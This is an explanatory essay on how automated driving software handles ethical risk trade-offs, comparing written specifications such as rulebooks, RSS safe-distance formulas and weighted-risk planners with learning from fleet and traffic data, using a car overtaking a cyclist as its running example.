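# Ethical driving software: continuous updating from fleet and traffic data, or full specification in advance

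## Ethical driving decisions and the ways software can settle them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Developers design it to work within an operational design domain, a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. Inside that domain, the software makes choices that a human driver used to make, and some of them shift risk from one person to another. For example, leaving a cyclist more room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic, and braking hard for a pedestrian exposes the car's passengers to a collision from behind. An ethical driving decision is any choice of manoeuvre that shifts risk or harm between people, whether in everyday traffic or in an unavoidable crash.

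Developers can settle what the software does in such cases by specifying its behaviour in full before the car drives, as rules, limits or weights that other people can read. Or they can train the software on recorded driving and keep updating it with data from cars and city traffic. Which approach suits ethical decisions depends partly on how the software works.

### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

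Developers usually divide driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of what is around the car. Developers already use machine learning for much of this. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the philosophers Basl and Behrends, describes machine learning as central to the detection systems, which have to make the car slow down for a vehicle ahead but not for litter. Prediction estimates what each road user will do next. Planning picks a path and a speed.

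*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planner built at Delft University of Technology carries out the last step. The software searches through short pre-computed movements for the path with the lowest total cost. The cost depends on the path's length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and compliance with traffic rules, each of which has a weight. A controller then recalculates steering and acceleration at every time step. Other developers replace the whole chain with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands.

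Every stage works with uncertain information. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The software estimates a 90% probability that she is on the pavement ahead, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that the car's blind spot is clear. To decide whether the car should change lanes, someone must also have specified how bad it would be to hit the pedestrian compared with hitting a vehicle in the next lane, which no sensor measures.

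### Rare crashes and everyday risk

Much of the public debate has been about a more dramatic case, the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Writers on automated cars replaced the tram with a car, and the person who could divert it with the car's software.

The thought experiment reflects a real problem. Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even a system with perfect sensors will sometimes crash. For example, a car surrounded by other vehicles at a red light cannot escape a truck approaching from behind with a distracted driver. In another of Goodall's cases, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants;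 hit the bus head-on, with moderate harm to both vehicles; or try to squeeze past on the right, which ends well if the bus corrects its course and very badly if it does not. A human driver would react in the moment, but the software would apply logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, so the outcome looks much more like a deliberate choice.

Crashes of this kind are rare, though. According to Goodall's figures for the United States in 2009, a vehicle was in a crash once every 160,000 miles on average and in a fatal crash once every 65 million miles. Someone driving 13,000 miles a year would take 5,000 years to cover 65 million miles. Even among fatal crashes, only some leave time and room to choose between victims. The figures describe human drivers, and automated cars may do better or worse, but they would have to do worse by orders of magnitude before fatal dilemmas became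 routine.

Small decisions about risk, by contrast, are constant, because the car's position in its lane and its distance to the vehicle ahead always carry a slight chance of a crash. Goodall pointed out in the 2016 paper that when software sets these distances, any imbalance in risk eventually leads to a difference in actual crashes. In an example from a patent, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. If the software aims for the least total harm, it moves the car away from the truck and towards the small car, since a collision with the small car would probably be milder. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who would not have been asked whether they accepted the added risk.

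In the Smithsonian magazine article *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich observed that any car approaching a pedestrian crossing faster than walking pace can hit a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow to be useful, so engineers have to pick a speed that trades safety against mobility. Himmelreich wrote that "algorithms become policy", because if all cars were automated, that speed would apply to all of them at once.

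These trade-offs can go unnoticed because the person at risk may be outside the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a 2026 paper on collective risk in motion planning, reports that the risk of a manoeuvre generally differs between the car's point of view and that of the people around it. Software that minimises only the car's own risk can therefore rate a manoeuvre as safe even though it endangers others.

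Himmelreich also called extreme situations a distraction, which goes too far for two reasons. First, extreme cases expose faults in everyday rules. Goodall notes that a car which always minimised injury would, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, choose the one wearing a helmet. Second, the software will do something in a crash whether or not anyone prepared it for one. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants a large share because those moments matter so much. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even cause more accidents. If the second programmer is right, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible could reasonably train on no such accidents and accept that the car will occasionally steer towards the larger group. The same training affects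 both crash behaviour and everyday behaviour, so nobody can settle one without affecting the other. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 paper on the fair distribution of risk, draws on a European Commission expert group that likewise treats dilemmas as the limiting case of risk management.

### A car behind a cyclist

Most of the difficulties arise in one ordinary situation. On a road with one lane in each direction, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car can stay behind the cyclist, pass closely within its own lane, or cross the centre line to leave more room, which puts it in the path of any oncoming traffic.

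Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues used the same three options in their simulations and assigned an interest to each of three parties. The cyclist wants distance and does not want a car close behind for long. The passenger wants to arrive. The road authority wants vehicles to keep to their side of the line. No option satisfies all three. Waiting delays the passenger and, if the car follows closely, also stresses the cyclist. Passing close saves time but endangers the cyclist. Crossing the line shifts the risk to the car's occupants and oncoming traffic.

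In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists from universities and industry about an automated car behind a cyclist. The road had a double yellow line that drivers may not cross, the oncoming lane was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting. Several specialists said that the car should cross the line and overtake, because trailing a cyclist for minutes causes stress, holds up the traffic behind and may create new dangers. Only one, the only specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind the cyclist. The evidence is limited because the interviewers asked what the car would do, so only those who volunteered a view said what it should do, and nobody was interviewed specifically as a cyclist. It does show that informed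 people will sometimes put other concerns ahead of a written traffic rule.

Their answer also depends on the empty lane. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, a 2025 paper, describes a cyclist on a similar road with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard driving software steered out to pass the cyclist, while the ethics-aware version kept its distance and did not overtake, which the paper presents as the better conduct. The law also varies. One of the Delft interviewees expected the car to overtake because, by this expert's account, British rules permit it when the cyclist is riding below 10 miles per hour.

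Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that the trolley problem presents a single choice with known results, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices with incomplete knowledge. Roff thinks such cars will most likely use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The software cannot observe the full state of the road, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, for instance whether a vehicle is approaching beyond the next bend. It then favours the action with the highest expected reward over the present and later steps, and revises the probabilities as new readings arrive. Waiting three seconds behind the cyclist may be worth more than it seems, because the car may then see around the bend and can still overtake. To calculate any of this, the software needs a reward that expresses how much a minute of the passenger's time counts against a small added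 danger to the cyclist.

### How behaviour is set and when it may change

Arguments about who or what should supply that value tend to confuse how the behaviour is set with when it may change. People can write the behaviour, or software can learn it. Either way, it can stay fixed permanently, change with each release, or change while the car is driving. A release is one fixed version of the driving software, identical in every car that runs it.

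Written behaviour is specified in advance. For the cyclist, it might be a minimum passing gap of one and a half metres and a list of conditions under which the car may cross the line. With learned behaviour, developers supply examples or rewards, and a training procedure produces the steps that lead from input to output. Basl and Behrends compare this to training a dog, since nobody can wire a dog's brain by hand to make it sit. Developers still make the ethical choice, because they select the examples and define the rewards. Roff points out that the mathematics cannot help unless someone already knows the right answer.

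The motor industry usually changes its software in releases. *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), by the suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA, drew praise in the United Nations working party on automated vehicles for a sequence in which developers build, test and freeze software before they deploy it. An earlier record of the same working party on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, lists continuous learning in the individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet, as an open problem for regulators.

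Four common arrangements fall into place on these two scales.

| Arrangement | How behaviour is set | When it may change | The gap left for a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Written | Never | Stays at the written value |
| Frozen trained model | Learned | Never | Follows from the original training and stays that way |
| Fleet learning | Learned | By release | May shift in every car when a new release arrives |
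| Self-learning in operation | Learned | While driving | May come to differ from car to car |

In fleet learning, the developer retrains the software at its own site on data recorded by many cars, then sends out a new release. In self-learning in operation, also called online learning, the software changes its own behaviour inside the car as it drives. Both learn from experience, but they pose very different control problems. A fleet-learning developer can test the new version before any customer's car runs it, whereas with self-learning in operation, new behaviour may first appear in a single car on the road, close to other road users such as cyclists.

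The table leaves out some workable combinations. Developers can amend written rules with every release. In Goodall's risk calculation, people write the formula and can inspect it after a crash, but its probabilities can update automatically with recent experience, and the values it assigns to different harms can change when society's preferences do. A trained network, meanwhile, can stay unchanged for years. Freezing it would satisfy opponents who fear that a car will behave differently tomorrow, but not those who object that nobody can tell how the network reaches its decisions. The usual contrast between continuous updating and full specification therefore compares the timing of changes with the method of determining behaviour, and a developer can accept parts of both.

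### The German Ethics Commission of 2017

Germany made an early official attempt to deal with both options. The federal transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains twenty rules and a commentary. According to TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the minister was keen to present it as the first of its kind anywhere.

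Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The Commission held that these decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, and that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may look back at the circumstances and find the driver free of blame. The Commission argued that a programmer, who writes a general instruction before any circumstances exist, cannot build that kind of judgement into it.

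The Commission still endorsed written rules. Its own rules require software to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people, and forbid any distinction between victims by age, sex or physical or mental constitution. In its commentary, the Commission concedes that even putting people before property can lead to bad outcomes, for example when the damaged property is a tanker whose oil spills or a power grid on which a city depends. It adopted the priority anyway because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. That is a reasonable defence of an imperfect written rule. Rule 8 does not favour learning either, since the Commission worries that a programmer and a self-learning machine would both take a life-and-death decision out of the hands of the person concerned. Rule 8 has little bearing on the car behind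 the cyclist. The Commission's demand that cars drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, is more relevant, though it does not settle how long the car should wait.

Rule 11 requires manufacturers or operators to continuously optimise their systems, observe the ones they have already delivered, and improve them where this is technically possible and reasonable. A developer who specified the behaviour once and then left it alone would not meet this duty. The rule does not prescribe a method, so changing the passing gap in a written specification and retraining a network could both satisfy it.

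In rule 18 the Commission allowed systems that learn during operation, and their connection to central databases of traffic scenarios, only if, and to the extent that, they improve safety. Such systems must also meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to vehicle control and must not undermine the other rules. The Commission also advised developers to pass relevant scenarios to a catalogue at a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Experience from the road would then improve the tests for all companies, as well as one company's product.

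Section 11.3 of the commentary defines learning systems as those trained during development, with object recognition as the example in 2017. Self-learning systems also improve themselves in operation, as when a car adapts its handling to its driver. The Commission noted that the knowledge of individual vehicles would then diverge the longer they drove. It wanted regulators to require that such systems be kept separate from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that they could assess situations correctly and comply with safety requirements. Self-learning could be acceptable for adapting the car's interface to its user, but setting the passing distance to a cyclist is plainly safety-critical.

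The Commission based this restriction on the state of the art in 2017, so better evidence could justify lifting it. Fleet learning also doesn't fit clearly into either of the Commission's two categories. Training happens at the developer's site, as in a learning system, but the behaviour of cars already on the road keeps changing, which was much of the concern about self-learning systems. Rule 11 gives some support to such updates, while the safeguards in rule 18 are meant for cars that learn as they drive.

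## Writing the behaviour in advance

A planner can follow a written instruction only if it can calculate how well each possible path complies. Before "Leave cyclists enough room" can affect where the car goes, engineers have to turn it into a rule ranked among others, a minimum distance or a term in a sum of risks. They have tried all three. The ethical choice is then how they order the rules, set the constants in the distance formula or weight the risks.

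### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described the method the developer nuTonomy used in its automated cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to a possible outcome, meaning the movements of the car and of everyone around it. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could return the time the car spends above 45, so that a car with good reason to exceed the limit does so as briefly as possible. A rule against hurting people could return the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. If every path breaks some rule, the planner still picks the least bad path.

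When the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the planner compares two paths by going down the list to the first rule on which they score differently. It chooses the path that scores better on that rule, even if the other path scores much better on lower rules.

In one experiment, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. One rule penalised any clearance below a minimum, and another penalised crossing the lane boundary. When the clearance rule ranked higher, the planned path crossed the boundary and left more room, but when the lane rule ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer. If the obstacle were a cyclist, the order of the rules would determine how much space the cyclist got.

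In another experiment, the team fed the planner data in which two vehicles, one in each lane, suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time, so a crash was unavoidable. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance for slowing down. The team then ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The car avoided blame but the impact was harder, which is a questionable trade-off for the people in the vehicles. Censi and colleagues think national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

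If a strict ranking places clearance above lane keeping, a clearance shortfall of one centimetre outweighs any distance driven on the wrong side of the line, unless a higher-ranked collision rule applies. Developers can soften this effect by giving two rules the same rank and adding up their violations, but then someone has to choose how much each violation counts.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning some of a rulebook's lower-priority rules from data, along with values such as the minimum clearance, so that the car adapts to local driving habits. They argue that this cannot compromise safety as long as the safety rules have the highest priority. But the clearance a car gives a cyclist is itself a large part of the ethical decision, and a rule against collisions does not specify it.

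### Safe distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses formulas to define when a car is too close to another road user. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the technology company Mobileye as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Since no car can avoid every crash, RSS aims for one that never causes a crash and that leaves enough margin for other people's reasonable mistakes. Its formulas express five common-sense rules:

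- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The formula for following another car shows how this works. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind needs some time to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars do not touch even then:

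d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the reaction time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. b is the minimum rate at which the car behind must brake, and B is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car behind takes 1 second to react, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind covers 16 metres before braking, reaches 17 m/s, and needs another 36.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops within 14.1 metres, so the required gap is about 38 metres. If the car behind must brake at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 24.1 metres and the gap to about 26 metres.

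Choosing whether to assume that the car can brake at 4 or 6 m/s² involves a value judgement. The higher figure allows shorter gaps, so more cars fit on the road and trips may be faster. In an emergency, however, passengers experience harder braking and the driver behind has less time to respond. If the road is wet and the car cannot brake at 6 m/s², the shorter gap is no longer safe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for the car in front. Nobody in the following car knows how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a high braking rate covers more real cases but makes the following car drive very defensively. At the extreme, it would treat every vehicle ahead as standing still, which would raise the gap in the example to about 52 metres. The three authors want regulators to set these values, and they allow different ones for human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

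Because the rule is a formula, people can prove things about it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car which starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, never hits the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the absence of collisions along the lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and extends the result to executable code. Such strong assurance would be hard to get for a network with no written rule. But the result holds whether the car's own braking is 4 or 6, so it gives no reason to choose one value over the other.

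RSS also leaves some of its ethical content implicit. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the RSS rules are not in a logical form from which people could derive their consequences. The paper restates them in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It treats the line between aggressive and assertive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. Someone has to decide where that line is, whether a developer writes it down or uses RSS to limit a learned model.

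### Weighted risk

RSS and rulebooks do not necessarily require an estimate of how likely each injury is. Weighted risk does. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall proposed a simple formula for comparing the paths open to a car:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

For each path X, the software lists the possible outcomes x. It multiplies the severity s of each outcome by its probability P on that path, adds up the results, and chooses the path with the lowest total. On the bridge with the swerving bus, squeezing past has a small chance of avoiding a crash and a large chance of causing a severe one, so its total may well be higher than that of a moderate head-on collision. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally.

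The example of the car behind the cyclist shows why. A wide pass crosses the centre line, and a close pass stays in the lane. The figures below are invented rates of injury per million passes.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to cyclist | Risk to car occupants | Total with equal weights | Total with the cyclist's risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Close pass | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

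With equal weights, the software passes close to the cyclist, although this triples the cyclist's risk. If the cyclist's risk counts double, it passes wide. The decision changes at a weight of 1.25, so a modest adjustment would change how every car running the release passes the cyclist.

Reasonable arguments support both settings. Equal weights lead to fewer injuries overall and count everyone's injury the same. A higher weight for the cyclist reflects that the car brings most of the danger and that its occupants are the ones who gain from overtaking. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) considers whether a car should accept a small risk to itself and its passengers to protect others from an equal or greater one. Even if it should, that would not settle this example, because the occupants take on an extra risk of 2.5 to spare the cyclist a risk of 2, so anyone who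 prefers the wide pass has to defend giving the cyclist extra weight.

Whoever writes the severity function must also decide which facts it uses. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that when a man and a woman of similar age collide, the woman is 28% more likely to die, and that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Software that could recognise age and sex would estimate harm more accurately by using them, but it would also steer towards people because they are young or male, which Goodall expects many to find disturbing. A written specification can deliberately leave out age and sex, despite the loss of accuracy.

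### A planner with several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich, describes a working planner based on weighted risk. At each time step, the software generates many candidate paths. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability of a collision with each of them. It multiplies that probability by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1. The estimate depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. The researchers fitted it to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age, sex and damage to property.

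The planner then discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, as long as some other path stays below it. In the researchers' example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would be too risky. In the invented example above, a limit of 2 injuries per million for each party would rule out both ways of passing, so the car would wait. If no path meets the requirements, the planner selects one based only on risk, without regard to comfort or travel time.

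Among the remaining paths, the planner adds the following cost for risk to the costs for comfort and mobility:

J = w₁ · average + w₂ · inequality + w₃ · worst harm − w₁ · responsibility

The average is the mean risk across all road users. Inequality is the mean difference in risk between pairs of them. Worst harm is the most serious injury that could occur, however unlikely. The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never to zero.

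These terms can protect the cyclist without a specific rule about cyclists. In the invented example, passing close gives a lower average risk than passing wide (1.75 against 2) but a larger difference in risk between the two parties (2.5 against 2). If nothing else counted, the car would pass wide if the weight on this inequality were more than half the weight on the average.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) reports the total harm from all simulated crashes, measured on the 0-to-1 scale. The earlier paper had used equal weights, but for the figures below the combined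 planner used 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for inequality and 0.35 for worst harm. These weights came from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men in Germany.

| Planner | Automated car | Everyone else | Unprotected people among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
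| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The combined planner more than halved the harm to unprotected people compared with the selfish planner, but raised harm to the automated car by about 6%. Some harm also shifted to people in other vehicles, rising from 3.16 to 4.23 when the unprotected group's harm is subtracted from the figure for everyone outside the automated car. The largest improvement came from considering risk at all. Minimising average risk alone protected unprotected people almost as well as the combined planner did, so the two fairness terms added little at these weights. Using only the worst-harm term was nearly as bad as ignoring risk.

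The simulation is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Many of the scenarios were so difficult that the winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of them. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so some crashes would probably not happen on a real road. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility term. Differences as small as that between 1.50 and 1.58 may be due to a few collisions.

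### Traffic law as the specification

A developer could take the car's obligations from the law that governs human drivers instead of choosing weights. J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford developed this approach with colleagues at Ford. According to *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a Stanford HAI interview with Gerdes, the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of when, if ever, an automated car may ethically break a traffic rule.

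*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) sets out ranked principles for how the car should behave. The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule if this is the only way to avoid an imminent collision. Otherwise it follows explicit rules. Where a rule leaves room for judgement, the car may choose a manoeuvre that helps traffic flow, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

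The permission to break rules comes from the necessity defence, which American courts accept when someone breaks the law to prevent a greater harm and has no reasonable alternative. Courts have also clarified some individual rules. In 2016, the highest criminal court in Texas stated that leaving a lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane is not an offence if it is prudent.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will still hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm regardless of severity, so the planner does not work out who would be hurt more. This spares developers the predictions that Goodall's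 formula requires, and it protects people who had no part in the emergency. However, the car must hit the pedestrian even if crossing the line would only have scraped the oncoming vehicle.

Besides forbidding a second collision, the restriction bars the planner from coming closer to the oncoming vehicle than the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care. A swerve that would hurt nobody could therefore be forbidden because it passes too close. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious distance can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they note that the RSS following distance is considerably larger than the law requires.

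Under the principles, the car stuck behind a cyclist at a double yellow line must wait unless the local rule contains an exception, because no collision is imminent. Several of the Delft interviewees gave a different answer. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. A developer who thinks a rule does nothing for safety should raise it with regulators. That is slower than programming the car to overtake, but it prevents companies from deciding privately which laws their cars will follow.

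Engineers still have to translate traffic law into software, and many legal terms are vague. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for American states, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", but a planner must be given a distance in metres. Appeal courts occasionally clarify such terms, though few traffic cases reach them, and each ruling applies in only one state. D'Amato and colleagues call this translation "far from trivial" in their introduction, which seems closer to the truth than their abstract's description of it as "simply a matter of translating the principles into engineering requirements".

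Researchers have worked on this translation for decades. D'Amato and colleagues mention a 1991 prototype that checked a new Dutch traffic code for gaps and contradictions, and a later attempt to turn Hungarian overtaking rules into requirements for a planner. They also review a proposal to let industry standards define what counts as reasonable. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. In a later talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes offers a simple model for putting reasonableness into engineering terms. The model leaves developers some freedom, so two cars could both meet the duty of care and still leave a cyclist different amounts of room.

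The difficulty extends beyond legal wording. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) observe that people have argued for over a century about what good driving is, and that no framework yet brings the many existing principles together. A developer who writes the behaviour in advance must take a position on questions that traffic law has been able to leave open.

### What writing it down achieves

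The main advantage of a specification is that other people can read it. They can see that clearance ranks above lane keeping, or that a cyclist's risk counts double, and object before any car drives that way. Goodall warned that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers inside a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. In Geisslinger's results, the paths of the selfish and the combined planner hardly differed in any single scenario, although the harm to unprotected people differed by more than half over the whole set. An observer would probably have to read the planner's weights to tell which one the car was using.

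After a crash, investigators can also work out which rule or term determined what the car did. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if an automated car kills someone, people need to know why. The benefit shrinks as the specification grows. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Few people could predict how a car following 200 rules would behave at a busy junction, even after reading them all.

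Repeatability is a weaker argument for specification, since a frozen network offers it too. A stronger one is that a specification makes public debate possible, although it does not guarantee that the debate happens. Censi and colleagues leave the most important priorities to regulation, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do the same with the constants in RSS, and the Munich researchers want a social consensus on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Their methods can use these values once others have set them. The Munich researchers also suggest that individual users might choose their own settings. That would undercut their case against selfish planners, since car owners would then decide how much a cyclist's safety counts.

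### Cases that nobody wrote down

Goodall objects to written rules mainly because no list is ever complete. Cars will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs, and computers apply rules literally. A car forbidden ever to injure a human being could not brake suddenly to avoid a crash, because its passengers might suffer whiplash. When the rules conflict or do not cover a situation, Goodall suggests that the car should brake and evade. This is a sensible default, but it can be wrong when a truck is close behind. The German Ethics Commission raises a similar doubt about standardising genuine dilemmas in its Rule 8.

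Developers can add the missing rules as they discover them, but this could introduce new errors. Censi and colleagues prove that a rule added below all the others preserves every existing preference, and warn that adding one anywhere else can overturn some of them. A forgotten safety rule usually belongs near the top, so adding it could change decisions that the old rulebook got right, and developers would have to check those situations again.

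Conflicts between rules are easier to handle, because a complete ranking always produces an answer, though it may not be a good one in every situation. For example, clearance should probably outrank lane keeping when the opposite lane is empty, but not when a lorry is approaching. The rulebook then needs another rule for the lorry, and perhaps a third for a lorry that is still far away.

A general formula avoids much of this. RSS calculates a following distance for any vehicle ahead, including types invented after its designers wrote the formula. Goodall's sum applies to a horse rider as well as a cyclist. The Munich planner handled city streets, country roads and motorways in several countries without a separate rule for each. The objection that a specification will be incomplete is therefore strong against lists of situations but much weaker against formulas for risk and distance.

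A formula still depends on what the software detects and predicts. Suppose the cyclist's risk counts double, giving a weighted total of 5 for the wide pass and 6.5 for the close pass, so the car passes wide. If the software has underestimated the oncoming traffic and the real risk to the occupants is 6 instead of 3, the correct total for the wide pass is 8, and the car should have passed close. It chose the wrong manoeuvre even though it used the weights the public had agreed. If the sensors miss the cyclist altogether, the weight on the cyclist's risk has no effect, because the sum doesn't include that risk.

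The Munich planner is open to errors of this kind because its collision probabilities reflect uncertainty about where others will go, but not about whether the car has detected and located them correctly. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the planner and tries to improve its choices with a better prediction network. A developer could do the same in a new release without changing any ethical weights. Some cars that used to leave the cyclist plenty of room might then pass close, or the reverse, because the estimated risks had changed.

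## Learning from fleet and traffic data

Developers who retrain a prediction network, or a whole driving model, usually take their new data from cars already on the road. Suppose one of those cars passes a cyclist with only 80 centimetres to spare. That pass can change how other cars drive only if the car records it, the developer finds it among millions of uneventful miles, the model learns from it in training, and a new release reaches the fleet; any of these steps can fail.

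### From one close pass to a new release

Cars generate far more data than they send. According to its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla does not record continuously, and its cars send two kinds of camera clip, each up to 30 seconds long. A serious event such as a collision or an airbag deployment triggers a safety clip, which Tesla links to the individual car. Fleet-learning clips stay anonymous, and Tesla receives them only from owners who have agreed to share data. In its *Data Provision Disclosure*, Tesla also lists software failures and service requests as triggers for data collection, and warns that a record may miss part of an event, for instance because of low battery power or a poor connection.

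Drivers can also trigger a recording. Teslarati reported on 2017 software that logged every time a driver overrode the automatic steering with the wheel, the brake or the control stalk. In a 2026 version, drivers who have taken over can select a reason on the screen, according to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*.

Most of these triggers depend on something that happens to the car or the people in it. Passing a cyclist at 80 centimetres may set off none of them, because nothing touches the car and the person at the wheel may not mind. The cyclist probably does mind, but has no button to report it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, searches more widely. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated Critic, a model that examines driving logs for undesirable behaviour, alongside feedback from riders and local communities. Whether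 the Critic flags the close pass depends on what Waymo's engineers trained it to treat as undesirable.

A developer can also test a candidate model on the road without letting it drive. The candidate receives the same sensor readings as the active software and computes its own path, but only the active software controls the car. Tesla announced such a "shadow mode" in 2016 to count false positives and false negatives, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016). A false positive might be braking for a harmless plastic bag, and a false negative might be failing to brake for a cyclist.

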